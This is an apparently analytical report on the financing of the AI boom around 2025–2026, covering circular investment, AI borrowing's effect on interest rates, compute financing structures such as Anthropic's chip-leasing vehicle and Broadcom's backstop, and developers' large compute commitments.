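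NVCA estimates that about 30% of the AI capital invested in 2025 was circular, meaning that it passed between the big cloud companies and the model developers they supply. Without that 30%, the $209 billion in the table falls to $146 billion, still more than AI startups raised in any earlier year. So suppliers account for a good part of the boom's size but not all of its growth. Their indirect influence may be larger, since financial investors have less reason to fear that a developer will run out of money if Amazon or Google has promised to keep funding it. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) warns that these deals also inflate the technology giants' earnings and concentrate risk in a small group of companies.

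Shortages of chips or data centers offer one test of the supplier explanation. A supplier with more customers than it can serve gains little by financing another, so if suppliers invest to increase sales, their investments should shrink during shortages.

### Fear of missing the winner

Venture returns come from a few companies, so a fund that misses the one dominant AI developer may do worse than a fund that overpays for five failures. Cloud companies also worry that a rival's AI could take their existing customers. Investors with these fears would invest quickly and pay more than current results support.

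There are signs of both. PitchBook and NVCA report that the time between funding rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies. S&P Global found that nine of 14 leading generative AI startups from early 2024 had stalled and been overtaken by others by February 2026. Of the ten best-funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or otherwise declined severely. NVCA reports that, across all industries, 67% of the startups worth over $1 billion that went public in 2025 did so below their last private valuation.

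The failures alone are weak evidence that investors acted out of fear rather than calculation. An investor who buys into 14 companies expecting two to succeed can be right about the odds and still end up with 12 disappointments. How thoroughly investors checked a company before buying would distinguish the two motives, but they rarely publish that.

The kind of investor has changed too. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of deals of $100 million or more that included crossover investors, such as hedge funds that also buy listed shares, fell from 60% in 2021 to 37% in the first nine months of 2025. These investors left fastest when safe bonds began to pay well, so the AI boom may depend on investors who care less about interest rates.

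### Did the money come from other startups?

Investment in other startups grew alongside investment in AI, so AI startups were not simply taking money from the rest. Other startups raised about $96 billion in 2023 and $110 billion in 2025, and they are on course for a little more in 2026. New venture funds could not have supplied all the money. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion from January to September 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, while startups raised almost five times as much. Much of the difference came from older funds, corporations and sovereign wealth funds.

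AI has probably still diverted some of that money from other startups, whose funding has stayed below half its 2021 level. In 2025, 101 first-time venture funds raised money, down from 457 in 2021, a drop NVCA blames mainly on a shortage of payouts from older funds to limited partners. High interest rates could therefore shrink the total available for startups while barely affecting AI companies, which investors fund first.

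### How AI borrowing may raise interest rates

AI borrowing can also raise interest rates. Technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with almost nothing in 2024, according to *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026). One adviser quoted there estimates that AI accounts for 25% of all corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years earlier. When investors buy Microsoft bonds instead of Treasury bonds, the government has to offer a higher rate to attract other lenders.

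The size of the effect depends on how much interest-rate risk the new bonds carry. A 30-year bond loses roughly twice as much value as a ten-year bond when yields rise by a point, so analysts convert bonds of different lengths into ten-year equivalents. In February the Dallas Fed (2026) calculated that $300 billion of AI-related bonds from highly rated companies could add as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents in 2026, about an eighth of what Treasury bond sales add. By June Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the same bank, put the share at about 15%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Neither estimate measures how far yields must rise for investors to absorb this risk, which is harder to determine.

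The investment firm PIMCO (2026) thought in May that AI borrowing had not raised long-term interest rates very much. The ten-year yield had risen by 51 basis points since February 27, the last business day before the war with Iran. PIMCO attributed 38 of them to traders expecting higher rates from the Fed, and only 13 to the term premium, which an oversupply of long bonds should raise. War and high energy prices raise inflation, which would explain why traders expected higher rates. But AI could have contributed to those expectations too, because data-center construction adds to demand for workers, equipment and electricity. PIMCO's figures also stop before the summer, when yields rose much faster.

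Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, rather than AI borrowing, for high long-term interest rates. AI shares fell after the November elections, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centers. Brooks argues that if AI borrowing had been holding up long-term rates, those rates should have fallen too. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the rate most important to the argument, the one that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years, did not. This evidence covers only one week, and companies can still sell bonds as planned after their share prices fall. Brooks's stronger point is that companies as a whole are spending less beyond their income than they did around the dot-com boom, while the government's deficit is large by historical standards. AI borrowing probably raised yields somewhat in 2026, but the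 evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

### Can expectations about AI raise interest rates by themselves?

Yields could rise because of AI even if no AI company borrowed a dollar. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post that became the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth enormously, and the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a simple version of the standard model,

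r ≈ ρ + γg + p

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth they expect in what they can consume, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer, and p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless.

Expecting AI to bring either rapid growth or catastrophe pushes up real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate. People who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to save. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if expected growth rises to 10%, or to 8% if expected growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

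Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within that time or the market was badly wrong. The market could plausibly be that wrong. A trader who bets on higher yields because they expect a catastrophe profits only if other traders come to agree before it happens.

The rise in the ten-year yield in 2026 does not by itself show that investors have changed their minds about the chance of rapid growth. By early December, according to FRED, the yield was 0.9 points above its level at the end of 2025. That is close to the rise in the example above, where even a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth would add about 0.8 points. But the ten-year yield is a nominal rate, so it includes expected inflation, which the war had raised.

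Economists have also questioned whether the theory predicts the right direction for interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. More of today's goods would make an extra dollar less valuable to people who already have plenty, but new goods might not. Someone who expects AI to produce treatments that add decades to life has a good reason to save for them. The claim that people who expect a catastrophe will save less has a similar weakness, because savings matter only if they survive, and a sensible person may plan for that case however unlikely it looks.

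In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which people differ, rather than one with a single average saver. AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. One possible explanation is that workers who expect to lose their income will save heavily in safe assets, however fast the economy grows. The extra return that investors want on shares rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20. If Maresca is right, capital could become much more expensive for developers while Treasury yields collapse, and those yields would be a misleading measure of what developers pay for it.

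### Why the correlation settles so little

Suppose a breakthrough in AI would raise AI investment by 50% if yields did not change, but it also raises yields by half a point, and each one-point rise in yields cuts AI investment by 10%. Investment then rises by about 43%. Someone who saw only the increases in yields and investment might conclude that a one-point rise in yields increases AI investment by 85%, when it actually reduces it by 10%.

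To measure how interest rates affect AI fundraising, researchers need rate changes that have nothing to do with AI. The war with Iran raised yields for unrelated reasons, but it also made electricity for data centers more expensive and may have frightened investors. Surprise decisions by the Fed have fewer of these side effects, and a study could compare how AI startups and other startups fare in the months after one. But there is little data. The boom is about three years old, and a single round can dominate the totals. Anthropic's round in May was equal to 18% of all the money that AI startups raised in the first half of 2026.

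Share prices would be a better test than funding rounds because they change by the minute. SpaceX, which owns xAI, already trades on the stock market. Once Anthropic does too, researchers can measure how much its value moves in the half hour around a Fed announcement, the window Marinho used to measure the Fed's surprises.

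## How financing costs feed into computing capacity and the pace of AI

A developer that has raised money still has to turn it into computing capacity, meaning chips in a building with enough electricity to run them. When it rents that capacity, interest makes up less of the rent than one might expect from the size of the owner's loans, mainly because AI chips wear out or go out of date quickly.

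### The yearly cost of a chip and of a building

Anyone who owns a machine for a year pays for it in two ways: the money tied up in the machine could have earned interest elsewhere, and the machine loses value. So

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

where the depreciation rate is the share of its value that the asset loses in a year. Take $100 of chips that lose 20% a year and a $100 building that loses 5%. At an interest rate of 5.75%, the chips cost $25.75 a year and the building $10.75. At 8.5%, they cost $28.50 and $13.50. The extra interest is $2.75 in each case, which adds 11% to the cost of the chips and 26% to the cost of the building.

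Most borrowers repay such loans in equal yearly payments that cover the interest and part of the debt. For each dollar borrowed over n years at rate r,

payment = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| Interest rate | Yearly payment over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | 23.6 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 8.5% | 25.4 cents | 10.6 cents |
| Increase | 8% | 24% |

The increases are slightly smaller than in the first calculation because the borrower pays interest on a shrinking debt.

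A data center combines short-lived and long-lived assets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Alphabet's figures for the third quarter of 2026: about 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centers, which last seven to 40. If the equipment lasts six years and the data centers twenty, this mix costs 12% more per year at a cost of capital of 8.5% than at 5.75%. An increase of one percentage point, about as much as Treasury yields rose between January and late September 2026, adds only 4%. Electricity and staff are additional costs that depend much less on interest rates.

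The life of the chips matters more than the interest rate. If chips earn rent for four years instead of five, the yearly payment on each dollar borrowed at 5.75% rises from 23.6 to 28.7 cents. That is a 22% increase, almost three times the effect of raising the rate to 8.5%. Lenders have little evidence on how long chips will last. Stefan Hepp writes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster models displace AI chips every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. However, SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave recently rented out A100 chips, an Nvidia design from 2020, until 2029. CoreWeave signed that contract during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what old chips will earn once newer ones are plentiful.

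### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research group that tracks AI trends, identifies almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Other companies borrowed this money, $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for buildings.

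A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it uses, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the lenders, who can claim the chips if the rent stops. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the chips that secure it. They are due to lend around $24 billion by summer 2027.

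The lenders fall into three groups with different rights.

| Group | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' losses if the borrower stops paying. Broadcom, which manufactures the chips, provides this one. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

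Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding. If the equipment sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would recover their $30 billion and the B lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If it sold for $17 billion, Broadcom would owe the A1 and A2 lenders $13 billion and the B lenders would get nothing.

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, so they would have accepted a lower rate even without the backstop.

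Over five years, borrowing at 5.75% instead of 8.5% saves as much as a 7% discount on the price of the chips would. The backstop therefore lets Broadcom offer the equivalent of a price cut of up to 7%, and pay for it only if Anthropic defaults. The benefit may be larger than the gap in rates suggests, because without the backstop the vehicle would have needed to find $30 billion more from lenders willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips alone, and they might have wanted more than 8.5% or refused to lend so much.

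Investors financed the buildings in a similar way. Five groups of project companies issued the $15.2 billion of debt to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf has promised to fund completing the buildings, and Fluidstack will rent them for at least ten years. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for this backing.

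Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt still costs 7.75%, two points more than the A2 loan. Epoch AI attributes this to lenders' worries about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise. On a debt repaid over twenty years, those two points add 17% to the yearly payment. The higher rate applies to the buildings, the kind of asset whose cost depends most on interest, but they needed only about $11 billion of debt per gigawatt, compared with up to $35 billion for the chips.

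### What other borrowers pay

The hyperscalers borrow on the credit of their whole business. The table combines the capital expenditure plans that Fitzgerald lists with cash flows from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and bond sales from Brill (2026), *Who pays for the AI revolution?*.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September | Bonds sold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
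| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | about $80 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | none |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | $25 billion |

Over the past year the four companies still had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Figures for a single quarter can be misleading. A $5.2 billion European Union fine accounts for over half of Alphabet's shortfall, and Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because other companies delivered data-center capacity late.

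Matt Brill, a bond portfolio manager at Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion, so they can support most of the added debt. The debt figure excludes future rent on leases that the hyperscalers have signed but do not yet show on their balance sheets, which PIMCO counts at $822 billion.

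Investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, had an average credit spread of a little under 80 basis points in late November, according to Brill. With ten-year Treasury bonds yielding about 5%, such a company can borrow for ten years at around 5.8%.

Oracle pays far more, although it also has an investment-grade rating. On December 4, 2026, its bonds due in 2036 yielded 8.91%, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*, almost 4 percentage points above the Treasury yield. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default for five years cost a record of about $385,000 a year. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* gives Oracle's rating as BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The sell-off followed reports that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its internal target. Oracle's contract with OpenAI was originally worth more than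 $300 billion, so bad news about one customer raised Oracle's borrowing costs within a day.

Oracle also raises money without borrowing. In its results for the quarter to August, Oracle (2026) reported free cash flow of −$5 billion and a sale of $20 billion of new shares. According to its results for the previous quarter, customers had also prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. Oracle doesn't have to borrow for that hardware, but its customers have to find the money instead.

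CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to developers and other companies, has no large older business to support its debts. Its bonds paid 9.675% when issued in June and yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Treasury yields had risen by little more than one percentage point since January, so most of the increase came from lenders' fears about CoreWeave or AI. Such fears can also fade quickly. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that in June the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a CoreWeave data center, compared with 10% the previous November.

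The 15% yield applies to investors who buy the old bonds today, while CoreWeave still pays 9.675%. Higher rates affect the company mainly when it borrows again. A one-point rise would add only $30 million a year to the interest on its floating-rate debt (后, 2026, *AI企业融资成本随美债水涨船高，债务风险几何？*). Its total interest bill was $846 million in the third quarter alone, four times its operating income (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

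CoreWeave responded to a yield of 15% on its bonds by changing how it borrows. Its finance chief said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt (debt without a claim on particular assets) through 2027 at current yields. Instead, it planned a loan secured on customer contracts, at 7% to 7.5%, and expected $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. It also raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast to between $37 billion and $39 billion. So the high yield did not make CoreWeave build less, at least in the short run.

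### How backstops hide risk

A backstop like Broadcom's costs the guarantor nothing at the start and doesn't immediately count as debt. US technology companies have reportedly given up to $300 billion of guarantees for AI chips and data centers in a single year, mostly disclosed in the notes to their accounts. In many of these, the company promises lenders that the equipment will be worth at least a set amount. If it guarantees $10 billion and the chips sell for $12 billion, it pays nothing, but if they sell for $4 billion, it pays $6 billion. The guarantees therefore cost companies almost nothing during a boom but a great deal in a slump. The research firm CreditSights compares them to selling a put option, which obliges the seller to buy something at a fixed price even if its market price has fallen.

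The guarantors can also run into trouble at the same time as the companies they guarantee. Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit depends on its AI chip business, so its guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would make Anthropic default. In an invented example, Anthropic has a 5% chance of defaulting and Broadcom has a 1% chance of failing to honor its guarantee. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.05%. If Broadcom could fail only in a slump that also ruined Anthropic, the chance of both would be 1%, twenty times as high. Broadcom has other sources of income, but lenders who treat the two risks as separate will charge too little.

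The value of the chips is likely to fall in the same slump, because if several developers defaulted together, their lenders would all be selling used chips at once. Nvidia may give similar guarantees on a larger scale. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and that it may choose to backstop up to $125 billion. Pooling many projects spreads the risk that one building is late, but not the risk that demand for AI computing falls.

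In a stress test, Hepp estimates that a severe fall in AI-linked shares would cause $60–140 billion in credit losses. Private-credit funds and their investors, mostly pension plans and endowments, would lose first, and banks much later. This makes a repeat of the 2008 banking crisis less likely, but the losses could still slow AI construction quickly, because a new special purpose vehicle needs investors to take its riskiest debt, and the natural buyers would be the funds that had just lost money. A default would reduce the next round of building more than the current supply of computing, since Broadcom or another company could take over the lease and keep the existing chips running.

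### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Investors lent almost $50 billion for a plan that began when Anthropic was small, and $4.5 billion of it had no backstop. Since then, developers' revenue has grown and more investors have become familiar with these deals. Brill of Invesco argues instead that the pace of building depends partly on whether bond buyers keep accepting more AI debt. Invesco may hold bonds of the companies Brill discusses, and Brill is saving cash to lend at higher yields later, so warnings about scarce credit could benefit Invesco. But Brill also thinks the large supply of new bonds has not yet hurt the wider market.

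The two views are compatible, because Epoch AI writes about the near term and Brill about what would happen if lenders became less willing to lend. They differ mainly on how much a few successful deals show about much larger ones. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence on this than it looks. Epoch AI calls it a good test because lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But the vehicle that borrowed for the chips dates from June 2026, according to Chicago Booth, after annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Lenders without a backstop supplied only 13% of the chip money. The case therefore shows mainly that investors will lend when Broadcom's and Google's promises back the debt.

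Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. At the prices of the Anthropic deals, 20 gigawatts would require up to $900 billion of debt for chips and buildings, 18 times the amount in the case study. The study also came out in August, before the worst of the bond sell-off, which AI borrowing may have intensified.

Lenders have since become more selective, but they are still lending. Brill sees them asking for faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings instead of construction sites. Riley Thompson of Mitsubishi Capital said lenders might want to finance 20 companies like CoreWeave, but not 50. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA expected AI companies to keep selling large amounts of debt, while companies in other industries might wait for yields to fall.

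Expensive credit has less effect on computing capacity when something else is scarce. Suppose chip makers can produce only a fixed number of chips, and customers will pay 23.6 cents a year to use each dollar's worth. At 5.75% interest, an owner can afford to pay the full dollar. At 8.5%, the owner can pay only 93 cents. If the maker accepts the lower price, just as many chips reach data centers and the rate rise reduces the maker's profit. If the maker can't afford to cut its price, or the owner can't borrow at any rate, fewer chips get built.

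Much of the evidence from 2026 points to physical shortages. SiliconANGLE lists memory, chip packaging, power and sites as being in short supply. CoreWeave had sold nearly all its near-term capacity, and an auction by Nebius, another specialist cloud company, ended 15% above its previous record price. Microsoft had money to spend in the third quarter but was waiting for data centers. Permits are another limit. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused grid approvals in August. In September he ordered the state's environmental regulators to stop issuing permits for data centers until the grid operator had reviewed the queue of projects waiting to connect, according to 后.

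These limits make a high cost of capital more harmful. If Lake Mariner stood idle for a year waiting for power, the interest on its debt would come to $248 million, and more at a higher rate. Lenders who fear such delays charge more for construction loans. Scarce capital can also change which chips companies buy. The analyst Ben Thompson, cited by SiliconANGLE, argues that buyers with plenty of money choose chips with the lowest lifetime cost, including electricity, while buyers short of money care more about the purchase price.

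Financing affected which companies could build computing capacity in 2026 and on what terms, but it probably did not limit the total amount built. A company that depends on continued borrowing could still have to stop building suddenly if lenders refused to renew its loans.

### How much a slower build-out would slow AI

Even a large rise in interest rates delays growth in computing capacity only briefly if lenders keep lending. Suppose a developer's capacity normally triples every year. A rise of 2.75 percentage points makes the mix of chips and buildings described earlier 12% more expensive, so a fixed budget buys about 10% less. The developer then reaches any given level of capacity about five weeks later. If it cut its purchases by 20%, the delay would be about eleven weeks.

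A freeze in lending would matter much more, although developers would still make some progress by learning to train and run models with less computing. Suppose these efficiency gains triple what a developer can do with the same chips each year. In a normal year, the developer also triples its chips, so its effective computing grows ninefold. If lenders stopped funding new capacity for a year, its effective computing would only triple. That is half a normal year's progress, because two triplings make a ninefold increase.

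The growth rates are round numbers for illustration, and the calculation probably understates how much a freeze would slow progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. If the shortage cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to twofold, a year without new chips would bring less than four months of normal progress. A developer could reduce the slowdown by moving chips from customers to research, but it would lose revenue it uses to pay its rent.

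Efficiency gains don't necessarily reduce the need for capital, because cheaper AI attracts more use and developers can spend the savings on larger models. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects the cost of running its AI assistant, Muse, to fall by more than 90% within a year. If usage stayed the same, Meta could free nine-tenths of the chips that run Muse. But PIMCO thinks that unexpectedly fast gains could increase demand for computing and justify even more debt, while slow gains could leave data centers without enough customers.

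A credit squeeze would also hit some developers harder than others. Google could keep building for a time with advertising revenue, while OpenAI depends on capacity that Oracle has to finance at almost 9%. Anthropic has $131 billion of cash, but much of its planned capacity depends on lenders' confidence in Broadcom and Google.

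## How debts and compute commitments create pressure to sell

Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered far more computing capacity than suppliers have built for them, and they will have to pay for it once it arrives. A research company funded by share sales can spend an extra year on a hard problem if its investors stay patient, but a company with $70 billion of computing bills due in the next twelve months can do that only if it has enough cash or customers to pay them.

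### Money that can wait and money that cannot

Shares have no repayment date. If a company takes two years longer than planned to make a profit, its shareholders earn less, but they can't usually demand their money back. A loan has set dates for interest and repayment, and lenders can seize assets or push the company into bankruptcy if it misses them. A lease on chips or a data center is similar, because rent is due every month for years.

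A compute commitment is a long-term contract to pay for computing capacity. Many are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that commits to spend $10 billion and uses only $7 billion's worth still owes the other $3 billion. The commitment stays off the customer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers, as Sean explains in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026).

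A developer can sign a huge compute contract long before it knows whether it can pay. According to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule*, a very large data center takes 24 to 36 months to build and payments generally begin on delivery, so much of the cost of contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 comes due in 2027 and 2028.

Some share capital also depends on sales. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses set targets. Anthropic has beaten those targets so far, but a slump in sales could leave it short of cash and delay Google's money at the same time.

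### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Readers of Anthropic's October S-1 put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment filed on November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The yearly averages below are based on the payment dates in the filing.

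| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). The full $900.9 billion is 11 times that, but the payments run for almost twenty years, so the bill of $117 billion a year in the middle row of the table is a better test. In the third quarter, computing cost Anthropic 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). At that ratio, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, two and a half times the October level. It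 would reach that in the middle of the period if its revenue grew by a little over 40% a year. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, though it expects growth to slow and will probably sign more contracts.

A Financial Times calculation that EconoTimes describes gives a much higher target of $602 billion in yearly revenue, which is far more than Anthropic needs to meet its bills. The calculation treats the commitments as about $1 trillion of invested capital and assumes a 20% return after tax, or $200 billion a year, with a 17% tax rate and a 40% operating margin. Anthropic has instead agreed to pay for a service over many years, at a price that already includes a return for the owners of the equipment.

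Anthropic could get out of some of these payments more easily than others. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. According to Zinner, it can leave those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Its deals with SpaceX have grown to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But after early 2027 either company can end them on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would then be firmly committed to only about $9 billion at any one time.

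Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total comes with termination rights or with conditions, such as the supplier obtaining finance and permits. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first twelve months, so these provisions would help little in an early slump. They could matter more if suppliers couldn't borrow enough to build, which would leave Anthropic with less computing capacity but also smaller bills.

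### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI has not published an S-1, so outsiders have to work out its commitments from announcements and suppliers' filings. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) does this for both companies, counting contracts at face value and leaving out data-center leases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited a much larger total for OpenAI of about $1.4 trillion in November 2025, but that included plans that were not yet binding contracts, such as a letter of intent with the chip designer Nvidia.

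| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Part known to be non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | none |
| Part with undisclosed cancellation terms | about $12 billion | $688 billion |
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | about $81 billion | nearly $50 billion |
| Contracts as a multiple of revenue | 8 | 15 |

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable because OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts. Investors who adjusted for this had put OpenAI's figure at about $70 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On that basis, OpenAI's contracts are about 10 times its revenue.

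OpenAI's spending plans depend on rapid revenue growth. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation, first reported by the Financial Times, in which OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. That averages $171 billion a year, against expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI expected to consume $278 billion more cash than it earned over the five years, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Its projected cash needs fell while its computing plans grew, partly because its partners finance much of the construction.

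Gradient Flow repeats a bleaker estimate that OpenAI's computing commitments will peak in 2027 at more than 200% of its revenue, and that without new capital its cash will run out in the first quarter of that year. The estimate comes from a commentator's model rather than a company document, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring of 2026, according to The Information. But even OpenAI's own projections assume that it can keep raising money, so the cost of capital matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

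### Why a fixed bill calls for growing sales

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, more than 40 times as much.

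As a result, a small change in sales has a large effect on profit. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If revenue had been 10% lower and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times as large. Growth has the opposite effect, because most of the computing bill stays the same as sales rise.

Anthropic acknowledges this in its S-1, writing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Companies fill this part of a filing with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of how managers make daily decisions. But Anthropic needs the revenue to meet its commitments whatever its managers think. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts,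 so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. Those odds depend on the forecasts being accurate, and Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since then.

A high cost of capital makes disappointing sales more expensive. Suppose a developer misses its sales target and has to raise $50 billion. It has to sell 5% of itself if investors value it at $1 trillion, including the new money, but 10% if the missed target has cut that valuation to $500 billion. Managers who expect this have a reason to push for sales well before the cash runs out.

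Weak sales at OpenAI can also make it harder for its suppliers to raise money, as Oracle found in December. On October 8, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion rather than $70 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% and Oracle's by 6%. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the falls.

### What idle capacity would cost

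If a developer had $800 billion of compute commitments falling due evenly over eight years, it would pay $100 billion a year, or about $274 million a day. Leaving all that capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $3.8 billion. At the rate Anthropic will pay over the year to September 2027, two idle weeks would waste $2.7 billion.

Anthropic could afford either sum. It had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $91.6 billion in its public share sale and another $26 billion by selling shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That makes about $249 billion before fees, and $3.8 billion is 1.5% of it. Even with no revenue, the $249 billion would cover Anthropic's computing bills for about two and a half years, leaving aside salaries and other costs.

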